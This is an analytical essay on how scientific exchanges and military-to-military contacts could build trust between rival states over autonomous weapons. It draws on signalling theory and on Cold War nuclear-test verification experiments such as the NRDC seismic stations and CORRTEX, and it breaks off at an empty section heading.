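# Scientific exchanges and military-to-military contacts as a route to trust in autonomous systems

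## What are these channels, and what kind of trust are they meant to build?

Rival states use scientific exchanges and military-to-military contacts to try to reduce the danger of accidents and misunderstandings involving their weapons. In a scientific exchange, researchers from both sides work on a technical problem, such as how to test a machine or how to check a promise about it. In a military-to-military contact, the armed forces deal with each other directly through talks, hotlines, visits and agreed procedures. The United States and the Soviet Union used both during the Cold War, chiefly to manage nuclear weapons and encounters at sea. The spread of autonomous weapons and vehicles, which act without a person steering them, has given governments a new reason to try both channels. This applies above all to the United States and China, whose ships and aircraft often meet in the western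 Pacific.

In a hypothetical encounter, a destroyer is passing a disputed reef in the South China Sea. A rival's crewless patrol boat has kept a parallel course for an hour. One nautical mile away, it turns towards the destroyer and closes at 30 knots, which leaves the captain two minutes to respond. A fault in the steering software could cause that turn, but so could an order to ram, an attempt to get a closer look, or interference from the destroyer's own jammers. The captain cannot rule out an attack, since Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with crewless boats full of explosives. Waiting is also dangerous. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that in the missile age the side that first attacks effectively tends to win at sea. Yet if the captain fires at a boat that has only malfunctioned,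 its owner may see an unprovoked attack in waters it regards as its own.

The parts of this case already exist. On 20 October 2026, Chinese naval forces shadowed the USS Charleston, a crewed American warship, near a reef in the Spratly Islands and demanded that such visits stop, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026). Nine days later, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported that one of the US Navy's drone boats was deploying for the first time.

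Such boats have had accidents in testing. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled, and another smashed into its side while officials were trying to fix a software glitch (The Japan Times, 2025). The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video of the moving boat riding over the drifting boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that carried the same investigation. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, attributes both accidents to software glitches.

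### Autonomous and uncrewed systems

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no people aboard. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out some actions without further human input. A boat steered by radio from the shore is uncrewed but not autonomous, while a crewed warship may carry weapons with a good deal of autonomy. For example, CNAS counts the Aegis air-defence system among the semi-autonomous systems that armed forces have operated for decades.

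American policy uses a narrower term for weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The governing rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers weapons on crewed and uncrewed platforms but not unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed American patrol boat would fall outside it however autonomous it was. The definitions may change, since the White House in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*).

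A remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one look the same from a destroyer's bridge, because the difference between them is mostly in software. CNAS therefore lists whether a craft is acting alone or under remote control among the things an outsider cannot readily check. Sometimes the only difference is a standing order. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Someone watching the drone in flight could not tell whether that rule was in force.

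Evidence gathered after an attack may also fail to settle whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

Software also changes while the hull stays the same, so a rival would see no outward sign of the change. The American directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms come to differ substantially from those that officials approved. Even the owner may not know at first why its boat has turned. The 2012 version of the directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists causes of failure that include human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks.

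### Safety, compliance and intent

Trust between rivals can mean confidence that the other side's autonomous system works safely, that the other side keeps to agreed limits, or that it does not intend to attack. Evidence that bears on one kind of trust can leave the others unchanged, and sometimes weakens them, though people often speak of all three as a single level of trust.

Militaries use test and evaluation to find out whether a system works safely and as intended. Sharing the results can make another military readier to fire on the system if nothing shows what its owner intends. Suppose, with invented figures, that the destroyer's captain expects 100 sudden turns from faults and 10 from attacks in every 10,000 close passes. A fault is then ten times as likely as an attack, so holding fire makes sense. If the patrol boat's owner shares test results that persuade the captain that faults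 cause only one such turn in 10,000 passes, an attack becomes ten times as likely as a fault, and the captain becomes readier to shoot.

Another difficulty is that a record of compliance is limited evidence. Suppose the two navies had agreed to keep uncrewed craft 500 metres away from each other's warships, and a year of radar logs showed that the patrol boat had kept its distance. The logs would be good evidence of how its owner behaves on ordinary days, but not of how the software responds when a sensor fails or what orders the owner would give in a crisis. CNAS notes that Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s, more than a decade after their navies had signed a largely successful agreement to prevent such incidents. A breach is just as ambiguous, since the boat would cross the 500-metre line in the same way whether it had a faulty sensor or hostile orders.

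The boats in the California collision were taking part in the same navy's test, and they collided even though no one intended harm. In March 2023, by contrast, a crewed Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. Better software in the drone would not have fixed the lack of goodwill. Assurances are weak evidence of intent, because a state planning an attack would offer them too. Theorists of signalling therefore look for acts that a hostile state would be less willing to perform.

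*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction among three dangers. An accident occurs when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders or operators intensify a situation by using a system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict becomes more likely when uncertainty about how algorithms behave prevents states from signalling clearly to each other. The captain at the reef could face this last danger even if the boat were working perfectly, because a turn meant as a warning can't be told from an attack when no one knows what the software is doing.

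### Who takes part, and what they can say

Diplomats sort contacts between rivals by the participants' standing, which determines what each participant may promise and reveal.

| Channel | Who attends | What they may promise | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track I | Officials acting on their governments' instructions | Commitments by the state, within those instructions; treaties often need approval at home as well | Whatever their governments have cleared for the other side |
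| Track 1.5 | Officials in a private capacity, together with outside experts | Nothing binding; officials can take ideas back to their ministries | Personal views and public information; secrecy rules still apply to the officials |
| Track II | Scholars, technical experts and former officials | Nothing on behalf of a state; they can publish joint proposals | Their own research and public information; former officials must still protect the secrets they learned in office |
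| Military-to-military contact | Serving officers and defence officials | How their own forces will behave, as far as their governments have authorised them | Procedures, contact points and other operational information that their superiors have cleared |

A scientific exchange can take place on any of these tracks. A weapons scientist who travels on government instructions is part of Track I, while a university engineer at a private workshop on the same subject is part of Track II. The engineer can speculate freely about how autonomous systems fail but cannot make commitments on behalf of a navy. The government scientist may know far more about the actual systems but be allowed to say very little about them.

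Military-to-military contact overlaps with Track I, because officers also act on instructions, but it usually deals with how forces behave rather than with national policy. In 2014, for example, the American and Chinese defence ministries concluded memoranda on air and sea encounters. Such contact also depends on politics. In CNAS's reading, China treats military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, whereas the United States wants them most when relations are worst.

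The September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping belongs to Track I. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American account, according to which the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and to set up a channel for SI incidents. SI is the Trump administration's name for all AI. An incident channel is an agreed line of communication for reporting or explaining an accident or unexpected behaviour, and a group of scholars could not have created one that binds two governments.

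Only a direct line between the forces could have helped during the two minutes at the reef, and only if the officer who answered knew what the boat was doing and was allowed to say so. Experts would have had to meet years earlier to help, for instance by agreeing on how a boat should signal that it has lost contact with its operators.

### Confidence-building measures

These channels usually aim at confidence-building measures and seldom lead to treaties. Such measures are usually voluntary steps that make a state's military conduct more predictable to others without limiting its arsenal by treaty. Lonergan describes them as ways to make tension and accidental escalation less likely by reducing opacity and helping rivals communicate. Shoker and colleagues stress their flexibility. States may act alone or together, the commitment may be formal or informal, and companies and other private bodies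 can take part. This flexibility makes the measures easier to both adopt and abandon than treaties.

Arms control goes further than confidence-building measures because it restricts which weapons states may have or use. States have struggled even to start negotiating such restrictions on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva in November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Under a confidence-building measure, a state with an autonomous patrol boat keeps it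 in service, but tells its neighbours more about it or operates it more predictably.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment, and it can accompany either a treaty or a voluntary measure. Lonergan notes that the arrangements of September 2026 include no verification. CNAS says that measures between distrustful states work better when each side can check them, so it favours commitments about things that can be seen, such as a craft's position, speed and lights. It adds that China tends to see mutual trust as a precondition for verification, while Western governments more often hope that verification will build trust.

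In practice, confidence-building overlaps with verification and arms control. A United Nations list that Shoker and colleagues follow includes "observation and verification" as a category of confidence-building. They also cite the data exchanges under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe as a confidence-building measure, although that treaty was also an arms control agreement because it limited the number of tanks and other heavy weapons.

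CNAS gives four traditional kinds of measure, and each would have done something different for the captain at the reef.

- **Exchanging information.** States have told each other about troop movements and weapons transfers, and have set up direct lines for crises. The patrol boat's owner might announce where its craft operate, or telephone to report that it has lost control of one. The captain would still have to decide whether to believe the call.
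- **Exchanging observers.** During the Cold War, states invited foreign officers to watch exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for war. Observers at a trial of the patrol boat could see how it behaves when its radio link fails. They would learn about the software in use that day, and a later update could make their knowledge out of date.
- **Rules for encounters.** Navies have agreed on distances, signals and manoeuvres for ships that meet at sea. With such a rule in force the captain could at least recognise the turn as abnormal, although most existing rules assume that someone is aboard to follow them.
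- **Restraints on operations.** States may keep certain forces out of an area or hold them at lower readiness. India and China restricted military build-ups along their disputed border, and when deadly clashes broke out in 2020 the soldiers fought with fists and clubs. CNAS thinks the restrictions may have kept the number of deaths down, even though they did not keep the peace. At the reef, a comparable restraint would bar explosives from any boat that operates near the other side's warships. A collision could then still damage the destroyer, but the captain would have less reason to fire first, provided that someone had been able to look inside the hull.

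## How can contact change what rivals believe about each other?

A navy that cannot look inside a rival's patrol boat has to guess what the rival wants. If it assumes the worst, it may fit stronger jammers to its ships and let captains fire sooner. These steps make the ships safer, but they look to the rival like preparations for an attack, and the rival may respond by arming its boats. Both sides can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. The political scientist John Herz described this problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma.

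*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) applies the idea to the competition between the United States and China over AI. The US government says it restricts technology exports to protect national security, but the Chinese government sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. China's industrial programmes have in turn made American officials fear that their country will lose its lead.

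*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a dispute among scholars over whether states can escape that dilemma. Offensive realists believe that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. Their opponents reply that some acts would harm a hostile state's interests so much that it would rarely perform them. If the offensive realists are right, exchanges and hotlines can do little to reduce states' fear of each other's weapons.

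### Costly signals

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is the best-known mathematical version of the optimists' case. Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A trustworthy state would rather return its rival's restraint than exploit it. Both kinds of state lose if they hold back and the rival exploits them. But an untrustworthy state also gives up the gains of exploitation whenever it holds back, so it has less reason to take the risk, which is why a costly signal helps a rival tell the two kinds apart.

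An example with invented numbers shows how the potential loss from being exploited affects a state's willingness to trust a rival. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 40% likely to be trustworthy and must decide whether to keep its armed boats away from the rival's warships. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to the state, being exploited is worth −5, and staying guarded is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, restraint is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 5/8, or 62.5%, so at 40% the state stays guarded.

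The rival then promises to show restraint as well. Promising is easy, so 90% of trustworthy rivals would do it, and so would 85% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 rivals like this one, 40 would be trustworthy and 60 untrustworthy, so 36 trustworthy rivals and 51 untrustworthy ones would promise. The state learns almost nothing from the promise, because the chance that the rival is trustworthy rises only from 40% to 36 in 87, or about 41%.

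Now suppose the rival instead opens a test range to the state's engineers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for each other in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. If 80% of trustworthy rivals would do this but only 30% of untrustworthy ones, 32 of every 50 invitations come from trustworthy rivals. The state's confidence that its rival is trustworthy rises to 64%, which is just enough for it to choose restraint.

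| What the rival is asked to do | Trustworthy rivals that would do it | Untrustworthy rivals that would do it | Belief if it agrees | Belief if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise restraint | 90% | 85% | 41% | 31% |
| Open a test range | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |

The calculation makes strong assumptions. Rivals are assumed to be either trustworthy, and always return restraint, or untrustworthy, and always exploit it. The state is assumed to know how often each kind would give each signal, see the signal correctly and care only about the average result. Staying guarded is assumed to be worth the same whatever the rival does. Small changes in the numbers can also reverse the decision. If 35% of untrustworthy rivals would open the range, the state's belief that its rival is trustworthy rises only to about 60%, and the state stays guarded.

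In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and each decides whether to cooperate based on what it stands to gain. If the stakes of the first meeting are trivial, even an untrustworthy state cooperates, so that it can exploit the other when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. In some range between these extremes, only trustworthy states cooperate, and Kydd argues that this range exists however little the two states trust each other at first.

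Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. They paired the players at random and gave each one payoffs that favored either cooperation or exploitation. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. They played two rounds for money and guessed their partner's type after the first.

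Cooperation in the first round was better evidence of trustworthiness when that round was worth more. When it was worth a fifth as much as the second round, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. But pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round far less often than the model predicts. Even with high initial trust and the most favourable stakes, they did so only 54% of the time. With low initial trust and intermediate stakes, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time. Many players were too pessimistic. Those who refused to cooperate when it would have benefited them guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

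The experiment counts against Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance. Trustworthy players found it hardest to recognise each other when they began with little trust, which is when reassurance is most needed. However, the participants were students playing for a dollar or two, and officials may reason more carefully.

### Small steps that invite a reply

If no single signal is enough, a state could send several. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One state makes a concession without waiting for negotiations. It announces the step beforehand, presents it as part of a policy of lowering tension and invites the other side to respond in some form. It then keeps taking such steps for a considerable time, even if the other side does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.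 Each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security, according to *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, a commentary from Harvard University's Belfer Center.

In Kydd's model, small and easily reversed steps may not build much trust, because a hostile state can also take them without giving up much. Repetition may help. If belief in the example starts at 30% instead of 40%, opening one test range lifts it to about 53%, which is too low for restraint, but a second, equally informative step would lift it to about 75%. This works only if the second step provides new evidence, and a state that opened one range as part of a deception would probably open the next one too.

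In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, tried something similar by announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence fits GRIT, and the Belfer Center argues that Kennedy had understood how mistrust kept the two superpowers from pursuing shared interests. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already given both governments a strong reason to want an agreement, so it is hard to say how much Kennedy's gesture contributed.

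### Experts who carry ideas into governments

Costly signals and GRIT are meant to change what one government believes about another's intentions. Scientific exchanges can also change what governments think the danger is. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the shared idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community, a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. The paper explains that leaders depended on these experts' theories and abstract models because there had been no nuclear war between two nuclear powers to learn from.

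The experts Adler describes belonged to several factions, but they agreed on enough to stand together against their intellectual and political rivals. Governments selected some of the experts' ideas, and those that lasted spread to other countries. Such a network can also suggest points negotiators might settle on, and its influence may continue through the institutions it helps create.

In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to study Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concludes that foreign scientists, doctors and other activists were at times crucial in encouraging Moscow to respond moderately, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He disputes the view, held by many observers, that such people made little difference and that President Ronald Reagan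 deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. Archives are better evidence of influence than the order of events, since they can show whom officials consulted. Even so, a leader who already wants a softer policy may quote foreign scientists to justify it.

Networks of this kind could reduce danger without making either side think better of the other. For instance, engineers might persuade two navies that autonomous craft often turn suddenly when they lose their radio link, and each navy could then include that in its instructions to captains.

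### Cheap talk and unwelcome discoveries

Some talk between rivals can be useful even though promises are easy to make. Yoder and Haynes discuss a 2013 model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay, who present it as support for offensive realism. The states in that model can communicate only through talk that requires no sacrifice. Real channels allow more than that, and even plain talk can help when both sides would lose from a misunderstanding. For example, a navy whose boat has broken down in front of a destroyer has good reason to say so, but an attacker would say the same thing. A history of calls that later proved true would make the next one more believable, but a navy would have to admit failures it might prefer to hide to build that history.

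Contact can also lower trust. In the worked example, the state's belief that its rival is trustworthy falls from 40% to 16% when the rival declines to open its range. If the rival is hostile, the state is better off knowing. But one trustworthy rival in five also declines, perhaps to protect its secrets, and a state that ignores this possibility will read too much into a refusal. Visits that do take place can also reduce trust, since engineers who came to look at safety procedures may see their own country's ships used as targets.

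### Does contact improve relations, or follow from them?

Contact and good relations often occur together. Contact may improve relations, but governments may also permit contact only after relations have improved (reverse causation). A new leader could also bring about both.

China's military contacts show how hard it can be to tell whether contact improves relations or results from them. The US National Defense University's *Visualizing China's Military Diplomacy*, which covers contacts between 2002 and 2024, reports that activity tends to rise when China's relations with a country are strong and fall when they deteriorate. It adds that many of the contacts are more symbolic than substantive. A newer dataset, *Diplomats in Camouflage* (2026), records individual meetings from 2000 to 2023 and could help researchers check whether meetings come before or after a change in relations.

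Most statistical work on military exchanges concerns foreign officers who train with American forces. In *Does Soft Power Matter?*, Atkinson (2010) tested whether countries that sent officers to American military schools later treated their citizens better, using data from 1980 to 2006 on countries with at least 500,000 people. The analysis accounted for war, wealth, democracy and lasting differences between countries. A country's odds of a worse rating for freedoms such as speech and movement were about 50% lower one year after it took part, and about 20% lower after six years, than they would otherwise have been. For torture, killings and political imprisonment, Atkinson found an improvement in only two of twelve versions of the analysis.

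Measuring exchanges some years before the outcome makes reverse causation less likely, because reforms cannot cause an exchange that came before them. It does not remove the problem, because a government that has already begun to liberalise may send its officers abroad and then continue liberalising.

In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin studied commanders who had attended the School of the Americas, an American training centre for Latin American forces. Their assignment varied much as it would in an experiment, so the comparison depends less on which governments chose to send officers. The study found that these commanders eroded democratic institutions and increased operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, without any gain against armed groups.

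Other studies examine effects on foreign policy. Martinez Machain (2021) argues in *Exporting Influence* that shared courses and friendships give foreign officers an affinity for the United States, which can lead their governments to vote with it more often at the United Nations. A later article by Martinez Machain, *School of influence*, found that human rights training improved the conduct of security forces only in very limited cases. Trainees in such programmes come mostly from friendly countries. Of the 72,245 people the United States trained in 2017, two-thirds were from Afghanistan, whose government then depended on American support.

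Research on defence diplomacy addresses conflict more directly. In *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, Kinne (2020) collected nearly 2,000 agreements on routine cooperation that pairs of states signed between 1980 and 2010, and reports that such agreements make militarised disputes less frequent. However, states that sign them may already be on good terms. Kinne also excludes agreements on problems specific to one pair of states, such as those between the two Koreas on their demilitarised zone, although rivals often need agreements of this kind.

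Closer ties between two armed forces can alarm a third state. *Deterrence and Restraint* argues that joint exercises embolden partners and escalate conflict with their adversaries unless the partners also have an alliance, which helps them restrain each other. Because states do not hold joint exercises at random, the paper first estimates what leads states into conflict and then tests what the exercises add.

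None of these studies measures whether contact between two rivals changed what either believed about the other. A fairer test would look at channels that stayed open through a political crisis, because good relations could not explain what those channels achieved during it.

### Shared interest instead of trust

Some participants doubt that channels need trust. R. David Edelman, an American member of the Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The American and Chinese governments both worry about an unintended conflict and about what terrorists or criminals could do with AI. Xiao, Edelman's Chinese counterpart, instead calls rebuilding basic mutual trust the only viable path.

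The worked example suggests that both are partly right. A state will act once its trust exceeds the threshold, which can happen because trust rises or because the threshold falls. Restraint required 62.5% trust because an exploited state would lose 5. If a deceived state would lose only 1, as it might with a telephone line for reporting faults, the threshold falls to 25%, and a state with 40% trust will join. Fear of an accidental war also lowers the threshold. If that fear makes mutual restraint worth 10 instead of 3, and an exploited state would still lose 5, the threshold is about 33%.

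Several of Xiao's proposals carry little risk, such as exchanging good practice on AI safety and keeping official lines open in a crisis, so the two may disagree less about where to begin than their words suggest. But shared interests have limits. Two navies that both fear an accident may still want different outcomes at a disputed reef, and a common fear of terrorists gives neither a reason to reveal how its boats choose targets. Each would still need evidence of the other's intentions before agreeing to keep its armed boats away while the other could secretly send its own.

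## What did joint experiments on nuclear verification achieve?

The American and Soviet governments faced this problem with nuclear tests, because either could promise to stop testing, or to keep its explosions small, and then break the promise underground. Between 1986 and 1989, scientists from the two countries tried to find out how much cheating they could detect. They set up instruments near a Soviet test site, measured nuclear explosions on each other's territory and looked for a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. Most accounts of this work come from participants who wanted a complete ban on testing, so their claims about its influence have to be compared with what governments did.

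### Scientists who already knew each other

The Pugwash Conferences, private meetings on nuclear danger for scientists from both sides of the Cold War, began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that such discussions sometimes served as a "backchannel" between the governments. In 1964, for example, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would not stop a determined opponent. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Citizen Scientist* (2019), two Soviet physicists who attended Pugwash, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, became important advocates of the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

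The American and Soviet academies of sciences opened a second channel in 1981, when their arms control groups began to meet, as von Hippel recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). The American members included physicists who had advised their government on nuclear weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet academy, chaired the Soviet group. The meetings were Track II for the Americans, but that label fits the Soviet side less well because the Soviet academy was a state institution that advised the government.

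In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space, and a committee of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking American colleagues whether they still opposed such systems. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists replied that they did. Regular visits followed, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026). When Velikhov became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, he already knew Americans he could ask for help.

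### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be conducting small ones in secret at its main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In October Velikhov asked von Hippel whether a credible outside group could come and check.

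Few groups could accept the offer. An international organisation of parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was able to accept, and on 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

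Neither government had clearly authorised the project. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who led it, recalls in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that a State Department letter neither endorsed nor opposed the trip to Moscow. When he returned in July with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials told him he had no permission to go to the site. He and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that the research did not depend on recording nuclear tests, and the team went to Kazakhstan. Hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, strongly objected, and Gorbachev suggested calling the project off. Velikhov told von Hippel he had replied that the team was already there.

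The stations recorded ground motion at higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. A distant earthquake produces mostly low-frequency waves, so filtering these out can reveal an explosion that happens at the same time. This mattered because opponents of a test ban had argued that a state could wait for an earthquake and hide an explosion in its vibrations. In Norwegian recordings from 14 September 1979, only an earthquake is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz there is a sharp spike from a Soviet test equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording of this kind in July 1986.

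The American team began with about a dozen instruments on the surface, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The permanent instruments went into boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and NRDC expected them to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. In 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons nearby. Because they knew the size and position of each blast, they could measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. They repeated the exercise in Nevada in April 1988.

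The first recordings showed earthquakes but no tests, and they could not show what had happened in the eleven months before the Americans arrived. Access to the test site while no tests were taking place also revealed less than access during a test would have, so a hostile government might have offered it too. However, the objections in the Politburo suggest that some Soviet leaders considered it a large concession.

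The House of Representatives voted on 8 August 1986 to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC reports that the project had influenced key moderate members. But the measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The stations outlasted the moratorium. An American university consortium and the Geological Survey made their own agreement with the Soviet academy in 1988, and the network grew to cover much of the Soviet Union. Seismologists could use it to study earthquakes whether or not anyone was testing bombs, which probably helped it survive.

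### Measuring explosions against a 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine report in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The limit had little to do with what instruments could measure. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, although the US and Soviet governments both said they were observing it. Each feared that the other would gain an advantage by testing larger weapons.

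To estimate an explosion's yield from far away, seismologists first measure the size of its waves at many stations and average the results to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield, and A and B are constants from past tests. The correction is necessary because hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the rock beneath Kazakhstan carries them well. A Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an equal American one in Nevada. The Nevada formula had also overestimated a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons for a yield of 80.

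In 1977 the scientific panel of the US Air Force's monitoring centre unanimously accepted that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine blame the weak correction, and say that with the best correction all the readings fell within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit.

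Even a correct formula leaves random error in the estimates. The US government described its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that about 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. It would be just as likely to be measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error to make its test look smaller.

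Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces the random error. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power of 1/√*n*. Three methods with a factor of two each give a combined factor of about 1.5. The table shows the effect for an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, after any bias has been removed.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Expected range of readings |
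|---|---|---|
| One seismic method | 2.0 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Two independent seismic methods | 1.6 | 94–240 kilotons |
| Three independent seismic methods | 1.5 | 100–225 kilotons |
| On-site cable, as the Reagan administration described it | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

The on-site method was called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. CORRTEX is called a hydrodynamic method because it treats rock under such pressure much like a fluid.

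At yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes CORRTEX's estimate by about 50 kilotons. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it based this on four trials in Nevada, and the claim applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. The method also can't detect a secret test, since someone has to install the cable beforehand.

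The two governments tried the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The participants were government scientists acting on instructions, so this was a scientific exchange on Track I. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada, where CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the *Washington Post*, which appeared to break the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

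The two results were compatible. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, readings for a 140-kiloton explosion could range from about 108 to 182 kilotons. The American ambassador to the testing talks said the yield was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right. But the US government had for years treated similar readings from Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used data from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres to estimate the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan at about 118 kilotons. They relied on a formula from Nevada, so the figure is less certain than it looks. The US government refused to release the official yield, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to publication, so outsiders could not compare the seismic method with the official one.

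Other evidence suggests that CORRTEX and seismic monitoring were about equally accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismic stations. A Soviet journal later published the yields of past tests. A Norwegian station had suitable recordings of four of them, and the seismic estimates for those four fell within the same 30% margin as CORRTEX. Four explosions are a small sample, and van der Vink and Paine, who drew attention to them, were not neutral, because van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for NRDC.

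### A warhead in the Black Sea

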